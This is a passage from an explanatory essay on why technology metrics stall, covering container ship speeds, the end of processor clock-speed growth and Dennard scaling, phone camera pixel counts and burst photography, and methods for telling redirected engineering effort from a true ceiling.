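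Ordering slow ships is also risky. In the early 1980s McLean, by then running United States Lines, expected oil to stay expensive and ordered 12 very large container ships with a design speed of about 18 knots. Oil prices collapsed soon after the ships arrived, as Old Salt Blog's *A Look at McLean's Clipper Ships* recounts. Rivals could then afford to sail faster than McLean's ships could. United States Lines went bankrupt in 1986, and all 12 ships were later bought by Sea-Land, which had once lost money on ships that were too fast.

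## Computer chips: from clock speed to performance per watt

In the mid-2000s, chipmakers began to put several slower processors on a chip in place of one fast one. A shipping line makes a similar change when it runs ten ships at 18 knots instead of eight at 24, which moves the same cargo on much less fuel. Chipmakers had less choice than the shipping lines, because a physical limit meant that extra speed required much more power.

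A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. PC makers advertised this number, and for decades it rose quickly. Intel's 8088 of 1979 ran at 5 megahertz (MHz), or 5 million steps a second. By 2004, Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.8 billion, a more than 750-fold increase in 25 years, or about 30% a year. In October 2004, Gruener reported the end of this rapid growth in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. Had it continued at the same pace, clock speeds would have passed 700 GHz by 2024. The chip that Intel (2024) advertised as the world's fastest desktop processor peaked at 6.2 GHz.

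### How smaller transistors made chips faster

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on its gate lets current flow through a channel beneath. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out the effects of shrinking every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, reducing its voltage by the same factor, and adding κ times as many impurities to the silicon. They built transistors with κ = 5 and found that the current and the voltage needed to switch them on fell roughly as predicted.

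Engineers call the resulting rules Dennard scaling. The right-hand column shows one generation of shrinking, with κ at about 1.4:

| Property | Multiply by | One generation |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Speed | κ | 1.4 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.5 |
| Area per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

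These results follow from the formula for dynamic power, the power a chip uses to switch its transistors:

P = α × C × V² × f

Here α is activity, the share of the circuits that switch in each clock cycle. C is capacitance, the charge the circuits hold per volt, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. In one generation, C and V each fall by a factor of 1.4 and f rises by the same factor, so each circuit uses half as much power. Twice as many circuits fit in the same space. The new chip therefore has twice the circuits, runs 1.4 times as fast and needs no more cooling than the old one.

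Real chips did get hotter, because manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s and designers raised clock speeds faster than the transistors themselves were improving. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) reports that clock speed roughly doubled with each generation, and that power per unit of area rose about 30-fold. Much of the extra clock speed came from deeper pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into more and shorter stages, like an assembly line. Shorter stages let the clock tick faster, but less of an instruction's work gets done in each tick.

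### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold it still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The rate of growth depends on temperature rather than the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it. Dennard and colleagues pointed this out in 1974, when it mattered mainly for memory chips.

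Thirty years later, leakage mattered for processors. According to Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, lowering the threshold voltage of a hot chip by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold. Lowering it from 400 to 200 millivolts would therefore increase leakage about a hundredfold.

Reducing the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold voltage would slow the chip, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. By the 90-nanometre generation of 2004, high-performance chips ran at 1 to 1.2 volts. According to the 2006 paper, lowering both voltages further would have increased the total power needed for the same performance.

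Designers accepted some leakage deliberately. Horowitz and colleagues explain that a chip uses the least power for a given speed when leakage is about 30% of its active power, because raising the threshold voltage to reduce leakage further would require a higher supply voltage to maintain the same speed. By the mid-2000s, designers had reached this balance and had no easy way left to save power.

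Suppose a manufacturer shrinks transistors by a factor of 1.4 each generation but keeps the voltage constant. Each circuit runs 1.4 times as fast and uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit in the same area, so power per unit of area doubles with each generation. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* fits trend lines to the energy a transistor uses each time it switches, which fell by about 41% a year in the earlier period and by only about 20% a year after the voltage began falling more slowly.

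Increasing speed also took the most energy when a chip was already fast. In a calculation by Horowitz and colleagues for a simple 90-nanometre circuit, a small gain in speed took about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. A designer with a fast chip could therefore save a lot of energy by giving up a little speed.

### Two slower cores instead of one fast one

A processor that runs at a lower clock speed can also work at a lower voltage. *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, a 2006 talk by Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, gives the example of cutting both by 15%. Dynamic power is proportional to voltage squared times clock speed, so the processor then needs 0.85³, or about 61%, of its original power. Two of these processors, or cores, on one chip use 1.23 times as much power as the original and can do up to 1.7 times as much work if the work divides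 evenly between them.

The talk rounds the power of the two cores down to 1. To keep it at exactly 1, voltage and clock speed would have to fall by about 21%, and the two cores would then do up to 1.59 times as much work as one core at full speed.

The example's assumption about voltage is optimistic too. Naffziger also lists the operating settings of an AMD processor that used about 95 watts at 2.6 GHz and 1.40 volts. At 2.2 GHz, a 15% lower clock speed, it still needed 1.30 volts and used about 76 watts. Two processors at that setting would do 1.7 times as much work as one at 2.6 GHz for 1.6 times the power, only a small gain in efficiency. A chip designed for low voltage could do better, but every chip has a minimum voltage below which its circuits become unreliable. At that minimum, two cores can stay within the old power limit only by running at half speed, so the second core doesn't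 increase the total work done.

### Intel cancels Tejas

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the next Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk. It moved the engineers working on both chips to dual-core projects (Burt, 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reports that this brought the dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months. IBM and Sun Microsystems were already using dual-core designs at the time.

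Intel's representatives gave different reasons for redirecting its effort. According to IT World Canada, a spokesman told reporters that neither chip had engineering or manufacturing difficulties and that dual-core products made more business sense. Paul Otellini, Intel's president, blamed heat. He said that without the change "we would have run into a power wall" and that "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W" (CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*). *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors* (MacDailyNews, 2004) quotes a New York Times report that Intel had publicly acknowledged a "thermal wall".

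Otellini's account is more convincing, since a company gains little by admitting that its main product line is nearing its limits. But the spokesman may have been right about Tejas. CRN gives the chip's expected power as around 100 watts, so Intel could perhaps have sold it and reached the power limit with its successor.

In October Intel also dropped its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4. The Register (2004) reported that Intel would instead double the chip's cache, a small, fast memory that saves trips to the slower main memory, and put more research into dual-core chips. In an interview for *Intels Barrett* (Gibson, 2004), chief executive Craig Barrett said that running ever more transistors ever faster produced too much heat. Intel would build on the Pentium M, a more efficient laptop processor, and "leave the speed game on the side".

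### Where the performance came from

A new processor may be faster because its transistors are faster or because its design is better. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, separates these two effects using a database of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers, spanning 40 years, starting with Intel's first microprocessor in 1971.

They measured performance with SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of programs. Older processors had never run it, so they converted scores from earlier tests, using computers that had results for both versions to find the conversion rate. They then estimated how fast each old design would run if a factory built it with newer transistors. The measure of transistor speed was the time one basic circuit, an inverter, takes to drive four copies of itself:

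new clock speed = old clock speed × (old delay ÷ new delay)

If the delay had fallen by a factor of five, for example, a 50 MHz design would run at 250 MHz. Main memory has not sped up nearly as much as processors, so a faster version of an old chip would spend more of its time waiting for data. The method therefore quadruples the chip's cache for each doubling of clock speed, and counts the extra area and energy the cache would need. It ignores wire delays, which makes the estimates slightly optimistic.

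Faster transistors and better designs contributed almost equally to the gains in processor speed. With transistor speed factored out, better design and software had made processors about 100 times faster since Intel's 80386 of 1985.

The database also shows that faster transistors alone would have raised clock speeds to only about 500 MHz by 2012. Designers had raised them much further by using faster circuits and longer pipelines, which grew from two stages in the 80386 to more than 30 in Prescott, the 2004 version of the Pentium 4. Over roughly this period, the transistors' dimensions shrank 16-fold, voltage fell by a factor of four and clock speed rose 200-fold. By the power formula, power per unit of area should then have risen 200-fold (16 × 200 ÷ 4²). It rose about 32-fold because designers saved power in other ways, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip.

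After 2000, transistors kept getting faster but clock speeds stagnated. Danowitz and colleagues attribute this to power consumption. Designers returned to shorter pipelines, which do more work in each cycle and use less energy. Clock speed therefore overstated progress while pipelines were getting longer and understated it once they got shorter.

Single-core performance kept rising with each new processor design from 2005 to 2011, even after adjusting for clock speed and cache size. Some of this gain may have come from compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the processor, rather than from the hardware. Better compilers raised scores on one SPEC program 18-fold on the same processor design. Many of the "single-core" scores also came from tests with a setting that lets the compiler spread work across several cores.

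In the data, performance rose with roughly the 0.46 power of a core's area. Doubling the area therefore made a core about 38% faster, while two cores of the original size could do up to 100% more work than one. This is why manufacturers didn't simply use their extra transistors to build bigger cores.

### Clock speed and efficiency in 2026

Intel's peak clock speeds have recently gone up and then down again. Its top desktop chips went from 5.2 GHz to 6.2 GHz over three generations and then dropped to 5.7 GHz, according to a list in Wccftech's *Intel Core Ultra 9 285K “Arrow Lake-S” Flagship CPU*. Test results from January 2026 in PassMark's *Intel Core i9 14900KS vs Intel Core Ultra 9 285K* show what happened to performance at that last step:

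| | Core i9-14900KS | Core Ultra 9 285K | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak clock speed | 6.2 GHz | 5.7 GHz | −8% |
| Rated power | 150 W | 125 W | −17% |
| Single-thread score | 4,829 | 5,093 | +5% |
| Score with all cores | 60,362 | 67,423 | +12% |

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a core carries out. The newer chip does about 15% more single-thread work per peak gigahertz and scores 34% higher per rated watt with all cores busy. The 34% figure is only a rough guide to efficiency, because either chip can draw more than its rated power when the computer's settings allow it.

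AMD's desktop chips have had a top clock speed of 5.7 GHz since 2022. TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* (December 2026) reports a leaker's claim that the next generation will exceed 6 GHz. In servers, core counts have grown far more than clock speeds. AMD's Venice processors, launched in July 2026, have up to 256 cores and run at just over 5 GHz (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core*).

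AI accelerators, the chips that train and run most large AI models, take this approach further. They run at about 2 GHz or less and do thousands of calculations at once, which suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic can be done in parallel. Nvidia rates its 2020 A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 400 watts. Its B200, which became widely available in 2025, does about 2,250 trillion at 1,000 watts. That is 2.9 times as many operations per watt, but the B200 also uses 2.5 times as much power. A little over half of the sevenfold gain in speed therefore came from efficiency, and the rest came from customers' willingness to power and cool chips that use more electricity.

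### How firm was the ceiling?

Clock speed probably reached a ceiling. The limit on voltage comes from the physics of transistors, so it affected every manufacturer. Buyers still wanted faster processors, and Intel and AMD competed to supply them, yet Intel's top clock speed rose by only 63% in the 20 years after 2004, or about 2.5% a year.

However, it was a ceiling on speed at a power and cost that buyers would accept, and what buyers accept can change. The 6.2 GHz chip is rated at 150 watts, the same figure that Otellini had called impossible to sell, and it does sell to a niche market of enthusiasts. Overclockers reach even higher speeds by cooling processors with liquid nitrogen, as the theory predicts, because transistors leak less when cold.

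Total power can't be the only limit on clock speed today. The hardware review site HWCooling reports that the Core Ultra 9 285K is far below its power limit when a single core is busy at 5.7 GHz, and it attributes the chip's lower clock speed partly to a new manufacturing process. The voltage that small transistors can withstand without wearing out and the heat concentrated in one small core probably matter too.

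Computers continued to improve because engineers redirected their effort. Those who would have worked on Tejas designed dual-core chips instead, and others found ways to do more in each clock cycle. The limit on clock speed caused this redirection, whereas Boeing changed course because airlines chose lower costs over a faster aircraft. Processors kept getting faster even though clock speeds stayed nearly flat for decades, so an observer who correctly predicted the flat clock speeds in 2005 would have been wrong to expect processors to stop getting faster.

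### Programs that gained less

Extra cores speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. If a share s of the work must run in sequence, the most that n cores can achieve is given by Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Naffziger considered 10% a typical value for s. Eight cores then make a program 4.7 times as fast, 41% less than the ideal of eight times. With 256 cores the speed-up is 9.7 times, and adding more cores can't raise it above 10. The cores must also exchange more data with memory, and Naffziger estimated that the power this takes would reduce performance by roughly another 10%.

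The change could even make a program slower. On the dual-core chip from the earlier example, a program that runs entirely in sequence uses one core at 85% of the original clock speed and leaves the other idle. Software companies could rewrite some programs to use several cores, but in 2006 few programmers had experience doing this, and the tools for finding errors in parallel programs were poor.

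Sequential programs benefited from larger caches and from cores that do more in each cycle, but clock speed no longer rose at the rapid pace that had once made old software faster on every new computer. A sequential program uses only one core of a 256-core Venice processor, and that core's clock is about a third faster than a 2004 Pentium 4's.

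## Digital cameras: from pixel counts to low light and software

Computer buyers still wanted faster chips when clock speeds stalled, but most camera buyers had little use for more pixels, so they lost much less when pixel counts stalled. The pixel count is the number of light-sensitive points on a camera's image sensor, and makers quote it in millions, or megapixels (MP). The leading phones stayed at about 12 MP for years while their photographs kept improving. Counts then rose again, to as many as 200 MP.

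### The megapixel race

Fujifilm's basic compact cameras of late 2001 had 1.3 or 2 megapixels. By 2008 Canon's PowerShot G10, a more expensive compact, had 14.7. A year later Canon replaced it with the G11, which had only 10. The Register approved, because the race for megapixels had forced makers to use heavier noise reduction, which made pictures worse.

Phone makers went through the same race a few years later. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2 MP camera in the first iPhone, released in 2007, as far inferior to almost any compact camera of similar price. Nokia reached 12 MP in 2010 and 41 MP in 2012 (Engadget, *The rise, fall and return of the smartphone megapixel race*, 2018). HTC instead released a 4 MP phone in 2013 that took excellent pictures in dim light.

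Apple moved from 8 to 12 MP in 2015, and Samsung went from 16 to 12 MP with the Galaxy S7 in 2016. Eadicicco reported in *Smartphone Makers Are Finally Moving Past Megapixels* (2016) that makers were instead promoting faster focusing, extra lenses and better pictures in dim rooms. Google also used 12 MP cameras in its best phones for years, and Apple kept 12 MP until the iPhone 14 Pro of 2022, which has 48 MP.

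### Why extra pixels added little detail

Most people look at a whole photograph on a screen or in a modest print. In an analysis of camera tests from early 2011, van den Hamer calculated that a sharp A4 print needs about 5 MP and an A3 print, which is twice the size, needs about 10 MP. A 4K television shows 8.3 million pixels. A 12 MP photograph is enough for all of these, unless the viewer enlarges a small part of it.

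The lens also limits detail. Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening, an effect called diffraction, so even a perfect lens turns a point of light into a small spot. The width of the spot, measured to the first dark ring around it, is

blur spot = 2.44 × wavelength × f-number

The f-number is the lens's focal length divided by the width of its opening. An f/1.8 lens focuses green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres (µm), to a diffraction spot 2.4 µm wide. The iPhone 14 Pro's main camera has an f/1.78 lens and pixels 1.22 µm wide, according to *Apple iPhone 14 Pro review*, so the spot is about two pixels wide. It would be nearly five pixels wide on Samsung's HP5 sensor, which has 0.5 µm pixels.

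Pixels smaller than the spot can still record extra detail, because most of the light falls near its centre. But the finer the detail, the less contrast it has. Suppose the camera photographs a pattern of light and dark stripes. It needs at least two pixels for each pair of stripes, and optical theory gives the contrast that survives a perfect f/1.8 lens in green light:

| Pixel width | Finest pair of stripes | Contrast remaining |
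|---|---|---|
| 2.44 µm | 4.88 µm | 74% |
| 1.22 µm | 2.44 µm | 50% |
| 0.7 µm | 1.4 µm | 18% |
| 0.5 µm | 1.0 µm | about 0% |

Real lenses do worse. A wider opening would make the spot smaller, but it needs a bigger lens, which is hard to fit in a thin phone.

### Do more pixels make a picture noisier?

Adding pixels makes each pixel noisier, but it mostly does not add noise, the random speckle in dark parts of a picture, to the picture as a whole, though many photographers believe it always does. Photons, the particles of light, arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average has a typical error of √N and a signal-to-noise ratio of N ÷ √N, or √N.

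For example, a pixel that collects 400 photons has an error of 20 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20. Four smaller pixels in its place would each collect 100 photons and have a ratio of only 10. Someone who zooms in to single pixels will see twice as much noise. But adding the four together gives 400 photons again, with an error of √(4 × 100), or 20, so the ratio returns to 20. Shrinking a photograph to fit a screen or a print has much the same effect.

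Van den Hamer cites the Phase One P65+, a 60 MP professional camera that got the same noise score at full resolution as in a mode that combined its pixels into 15 million. Both scores came from one sensor with fairly large pixels, so they show that combining pixels works well but don't rule out some advantage for a sensor built with 15 million larger pixels.

Small pixels do have disadvantages. The wiring and the borders between pixels take up space, so four small pixels may catch less light than one large one. The electronics also add a little error each time they read a pixel. If that error is 2 electrons and a deep shadow yields 16 electrons in total over the same area, one large pixel has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.6 and four small ones together have 2.8. In bright light the difference would be too small to notice.

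Canon claimed that the G11 improved on the G10's noise by up to two stops, which would mean equally clean pictures in a quarter of the light. Reducing the resolution from 14.7 to 10 megapixels made room for pixels with 47% more area, but that accounts for only about half a stop, even when comparing single pixels. Most of the claimed improvement must have come from a better sensor or better processing.

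### Larger sensors and back-side illumination

The most direct way to reduce noise is to collect more light. Delbracio and colleagues give the size of a typical phone sensor as 5 × 4 mm, while the sensor in a full-frame professional camera measures 36 × 24 mm, 43 times the area. Phone makers have gradually closed some of this gap. The iPhone 14 Pro's main sensor is 65% larger than its predecessor's, according to iMore's *iPhone 14 Pro camera*. But a larger sensor needs a larger lens further from it. Nokia's 41 MP phone had a sensor almost as big as those in some expensive compact cameras, and a conspicuous hump on its back to make room for the optics.

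Makers also found ways to waste less light. In older sensors, light had to pass between metal wires to reach the light-sensitive layer. A back-side illuminated sensor is turned over so that the wires lie behind this layer. The iPhone 4, released in 2010, was among the early phones with such a sensor. Scientific American reported that the phone's 5 MP camera beat some 8 MP rivals and did well in low light.

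The same research made smaller pixels practical. Samsung separates the HP5's pixels with deep trenches that stop light from leaking between them. It also says that a second gate for moving charge out of each pixel lets the pixel hold up to 66% more charge. A maker could use such improvements to produce cleaner pictures at the same pixel count, or to add pixels at the same quality.

### Google's HDR+

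A phone's small lens opening lets in roughly a hundred times less light than a typical professional camera's, but the phone has about a hundred times as much computing power. Google used that power to combine several photographs into one. It introduced the method, called HDR+, in 2014, and Hasinoff, Sharlet and colleagues (2016), in *Burst photography for high dynamic range and low-light imaging on mobile cameras*, described how it works:

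1. The phone compares the scene with about 4,500 examples that the team had adjusted by hand, and chooses an exposure low enough to keep detail in the bright areas.
2. It takes a burst of two to eight frames, all with the same exposure. Frames with different exposures differ in noise and blur, which makes them harder to line up.
3. It picks the sharpest of the first three frames as the reference.
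4. It divides the reference into small tiles and looks for the best match to each tile in every other frame. It starts with a very coarse version of the picture and repeats the search on finer ones.
5. It merges the matching tiles with the reference.
6. It fills in missing colour information, corrects the colours, brightens the shadows and sharpens the result.

The merge has to cope with people and objects that moved between frames. For each tile, the software mixes the other frame with the reference:

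result = (1 − A) × other frame + A × reference

A = D² ÷ (D² + cσ²)

Here D is the difference between the two tiles, σ² is the expected amount of noise, and c is a constant that sets how readily the software merges. If D² is a ninth of cσ², A is 0.1 and the other frame makes up 90% of the mixture. If D² is nine times cσ², something has probably moved, and the other frame makes up only 10%. The software does this calculation separately for coarse and fine detail, so it can reject one and keep the other. It then averages the results for all the frames.

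Averaging N well-aligned frames cuts random noise by a factor of √N, so the eight frames that HDR+ allows cut it about 2.8-fold. Eight frames collect as much light as one frame from a sensor with eight times the area. The gain over an ordinary photograph is smaller, because HDR+ underexposes every frame to preserve detail in bright areas. One long exposure could also collect more light, but software can align separate frames more easily than it can remove the blur from a shaking hand.

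The whole process took up to 4 seconds on phones of the time. It could leave noise or faint ghosts around fast-moving subjects, and in very dark scenes the phone's focus and colour correction began to fail. Hasinoff and colleagues, all at Google, admit that a general claim of better image quality is hard to prove. They point to good reviews and independent test scores, and published thousands of bursts so others could check their results.

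Google later adapted the method to even darker scenes. In *Handheld Mobile Photography in Very Low Light*, Liba, Murthy and colleagues adjust the burst to how much the scene is moving and use machine learning to correct the colours. According to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025), burst methods very likely produced most digital photographs by 2025.

Mixing exposures has become more practical too. *Lucky High Dynamic Range Smartphone Imaging* (2026) uses small neural networks, fast enough to run on a phone, to align and merge frames with very different exposures. The networks are unlikely to invent detail because every pixel in the final picture is a weighted mixture of pixels the camera recorded.

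### Pixel binning and the return of high counts

In 2018 Sony announced a 48 MP phone sensor that could also work as a 12 MP one. Each pixel on an ordinary sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and neighbouring pixels have different colours. Sony's Quad Bayer design puts the same colour over each block of four pixels. In dim light the camera combines each block into one large pixel, a process called binning. In bright light it can keep all 48 million pixels, but software must first estimate what a sensor with the ordinary colour pattern would have recorded. *MIPI 2022 Challenge on Quad-Bayer Re-mosaic* (2022) warns that this step, called remosaicing, can produce false colours and spurious patterns.

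Newer sensors use blocks of 16 pixels. Singh and Singh (2023) explain in *Double Binnable RGB, RGBW and LMS Color Filter Arrays* that the chip can combine the charge from several pixels before measuring it. This reduces the reading error that puts small pixels at a disadvantage in the dark.

Recent sensors have very different pixel counts but produce similar binned pictures:

| Sensor | Full count | Pixel width | Pixels combined | Binned picture | Combined width |
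|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro (2022) | 48 MP | 1.22 µm | 4 | 12 MP | 2.44 µm |
| Samsung HP2 (2023) | 200 MP | 0.6 µm | 16 | 12.5 MP | 2.4 µm |
| Samsung HP5 (2025) | 200 MP | 0.5 µm | 16 | 12.5 MP | 2.0 µm |
| Sony LYTIA 901 (2025) | 200 MP | 0.7 µm | 16 | 12.5 MP | 2.8 µm |

The iPhone's figures come from Apple (2022) and the HP2's from PRONEWS's *Samsung Electronics has announced the latest 200 million pixel image sensor*. The other two sets come from Samsung's *Inside ISOCELL HP5* and TechInsights' *Sony Launches First 200MP Smartphone Image Sensor, Challenging Samsung’s High-Resolution Lead* (2025). The combined pixels are all close in size to the 2.4 µm blur spot of an f/1.8 lens, so binning loses less detail than one would expect from the pixel counts.

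The extra pixels are mainly used for zoom. To zoom in twofold without moving any lenses, a camera uses only the middle quarter of its sensor. That leaves 3 MP on a 12 MP sensor and 12 MP on a 48 MP one. At fourfold zoom, a 200 MP sensor still has 12.5 MP. Samsung's *What Defines a True 200-Megapixel Experience?* compares the quality at this setting to that of an unzoomed photograph.

That is true of the pixel count, but it overstates the quality of the picture. At fourfold zoom the camera uses only a sixteenth of the sensor, so at the same exposure it collects a sixteenth of the light and has about a quarter of the signal-to-noise ratio. Zooming this way also enlarges the lens's blur. A good separate telephoto lens avoids the added blur, but it takes up space and makes the phone more expensive.

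High pixel counts also give the software more data to use. According to PetaPixel's *Sony’s New 200MP Sensor Promises Nearly 17 Stops of Dynamic Range* (2025), Sony built a machine-learning remosaicing system into the LYTIA 901 sensor, and this system allows 4K video at 30 frames a second with up to fourfold zoom. In June 2026, Sony announced a sensor of about 64 MP. Sony says a new pixel layout and algorithm give it over 20% higher definition than the company's conventional product (Sony, 2026).

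### What the resumed count measures

More than half of the phones shipped in the second quarter of 2024 had a camera of at least 50 MP, according to Digital Camera World's *Have we reached the limits of phone camera hardware*. Yet buyers noticed little difference between counts such as 48 and 60 MP. High pixel counts still help to sell phones, so their return is weak evidence that ordinary pictures needed more pixels.

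The count stayed at 12 MP for a long time even though manufacturers could go higher. Nokia had sold a 41 MP phone three years before Apple reached 12, and Apple later quadrupled its count in one generation. Phones were much closer to the limits of how much detail a small lens could deliver and how much people could see in a whole photograph. This case is closer to Christensen's performance oversupply than anything in the history of cars or chips, although users still wanted better pictures in the dark.

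In 2010 a phone's megapixel figure was usually the resolution of its photographs. For a phone with a binned sensor, it is the maximum resolution, which the user may rarely choose. A chart combining the old and new figures would show a 16-fold rise, from 12.5 to 200 MP, even if the newer phone's everyday photographs still had 12.5 MP.

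## How to tell redirected effort from a ceiling

A metric that went flat because engineers redirected their effort would start improving again at a reasonable cost if they went back to it, whereas one at a ceiling would hardly move. Observers can rarely run this experiment, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. The histories of cars, airliners, ships, chips and cameras suggest seven questions to ask, though the answer to any one can mislead.

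### Did effort aimed at the metric fall?

An observer can look for a drop in the people, money or (for an AI model) computing power devoted to improving the metric. Intel moved its Tejas engineers to dual-core chips in 2004, and Boeing moved most of its Sonic Cruiser resources to the design that became the 787.

Total research budgets can hide a shift in effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how much research various technologies need to keep improving. One version of its count for chips uses patents to estimate how much of each company's research was relevant. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% in 2010, so this version leaves out most of Intel's later research. Patents are a crude guide, since a company may file an idea for a better chip under computing instead of semiconductors.

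Effort also falls when engineers reach a ceiling, as it did at Intel. The order of events may not show which explanation is right, because a company that sees a limit coming can move its engineers before the metric goes flat. Steady effort is more informative, because if just as many people keep trying to improve the metric and it still stops improving, redirected effort can't be the explanation.

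### Did other attributes improve faster as it slowed?

If engineers have shifted their effort from one attribute to another, the second should improve. The Boeing 747 cruised only slightly faster than the 707, but it could carry far more traffic, mostly because it was larger. The Geography of Transport Systems estimates that if both flew ten hours a day, the 747 could provide 3.5 times as many passenger-kilometres in a year.

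However, products have so many attributes that some usually improve even when overall progress is slowing. American cars gained power while their fuel economy was flat, yet slower overall progress explained about half of the slowdown in fuel economy. To detect slower overall progress, an observer has to combine the attributes and estimate how fast the trade-off frontier between them is moving, as Knittel did for cars.

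### Estimating the frontier

An older method comes from aircraft engines. In 1973 Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson, at the American research institute RAND, used past turbine engines to relate an engine's characteristics to the date when it was ready for use. In simplified form, the equation is

expected year = a + b₁ ln(thrust) + b₂ ln(weight) + b₃ ln(fuel consumption) + …

The result is the year in which an engine with those characteristics would normally pass its 150-hour qualification test. Nelson and Timson (1974), in *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs*, call this the engine's time of arrival. They found that adding it to the usual variables gave better estimates of an engine's cost.

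Suppose engines from 1960, 1965 and 1970 all have the same thrust, but each is lighter and burns less fuel than the one before. If the equation dates them to 1960, 1965 and 1970, the frontier kept moving at its usual pace, and engineers used the gains to reduce weight and fuel use instead of raising thrust. If it dates them to 1960, 1962 and 1963, progress slowed across everything in the equation.

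An engine maker that spent those years making its engines quieter would also seem to have slowed down, because the equation has no term for noise. *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products* (Alexander and Mitchell, 1984) estimated progress in milling machines, airliners and turbine engines, and concluded that omitted variables made this kind of measurement unreliable.

Later researchers turned to data envelopment analysis, which needs no formula for the trade-off. Anderson, Färe and colleagues applied it to computer chips in *Further Examination of Moore's Law*, arguing that transistor count gives only a limited view of the technology. Lim and Anderson explain in *Incorporating Value Judgment in Technology Forecasting Using Data Envelopment Analysis* that the method rates each product using the weights most favorable to it. A fast chip gets credit mainly for speed, and an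 efficient one mainly for efficiency.

For example, suppose the two best chips on sale have these scores, and a new chip appears five years later:

| Chip | Speed | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chip | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Efficient chip | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| New chip, five years later | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The method assumes that designers could also have built any mixture of the first two chips, so the old frontier is a straight line on which the two scores add up to 14. The new chip's scores add up to 18, which is 29% beyond that line, or an advance of 5.2% a year, even though the top speed has not changed.

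Because the weights can be chosen freely, a product can reach the frontier by being the best at one minor thing, so the more attributes an analyst includes, the harder it is to detect a stall. The results can also depend on the software. Lim, Anderson and Inman (2014), in *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting*, found that the standard method could give different forecasts for the same fighter jets and airliners, because several solutions were equally good. They want researchers to state the rule used to choose among those solutions.

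### Can specialists go much further?

Racing teams, navies and hobbyists accept trade-offs that ordinary buyers won't. If their machines far exceed the mass-market figure, that figure is not a physical limit. In the late 1970s a 3-litre Formula One engine made close to 500 horsepower, while the average new American vehicle had little more than 100. The SL-7 container ships that the US Navy bought could sail at 33 knots, more than twice the average speed of container ships today. In 2000 Honda's two-seat Insight hybrid went more than twice as far on a gallon as the average new vehicle.

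With chips, by contrast, overclockers had reached only a little over 9 GHz by 2025 even with extreme cooling, about 50% above the clock speed of the fastest desktop chip on sale.

A specialist's machine may be too different from ordinary products for a fair comparison, though. The racing engine needed a rebuild after a few hours of hard use. Concorde flew more than twice as fast as other airliners but burned far more fuel per passenger. Such machines prove that the metric can go higher, but ordinary buyers might reject any product that matched them.

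### Does the metric respond to prices and rules?

If engineers stopped improving a metric because other work was more valuable, they should return to it when its value rises. The fuel economy of American cars rose after 2004 as petrol became more expensive and Congress tightened the standards. By contrast, cheap fuel made flying fast less expensive between 1987 and 2004, but no new subsonic airliner cruised much faster than the old ones.

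A slow response can look like no response. Fuel prices affect the design efficiency of new ships about six years later, so an observer who checked after only two years would miss the effect. Prices and rules also tend to change along with other things, such as freight rates.

How much a metric improves matters more than whether it improves at all, because even a metric close to its ceiling will usually improve a little with enough money, as the tent's weight did.

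### Did sustained effort yield less and less?

Bloom and colleagues measure this with

research productivity = growth rate of the metric ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. The OECD points out that this is not a headcount, because some of the spending goes to equipment and materials.

Suppose a metric's growth falls from 10% a year to 1%. If the number of researchers has fallen from 1,000 to 100, each one achieves as much as before, and the loss of researchers explains the slowdown. If there are still 1,000 researchers, their productivity has fallen by 90%. This comparison assumes that a tenth of the researchers would make a tenth of the progress. They might make more, since large groups duplicate some work.

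In their best-known result, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. They treat the pace of Moore's law, a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as constant over that period, while research effort grew 18-fold. Most other ways of counting research effort give a factor between 8 and 26, but the factor for Intel alone is 347.

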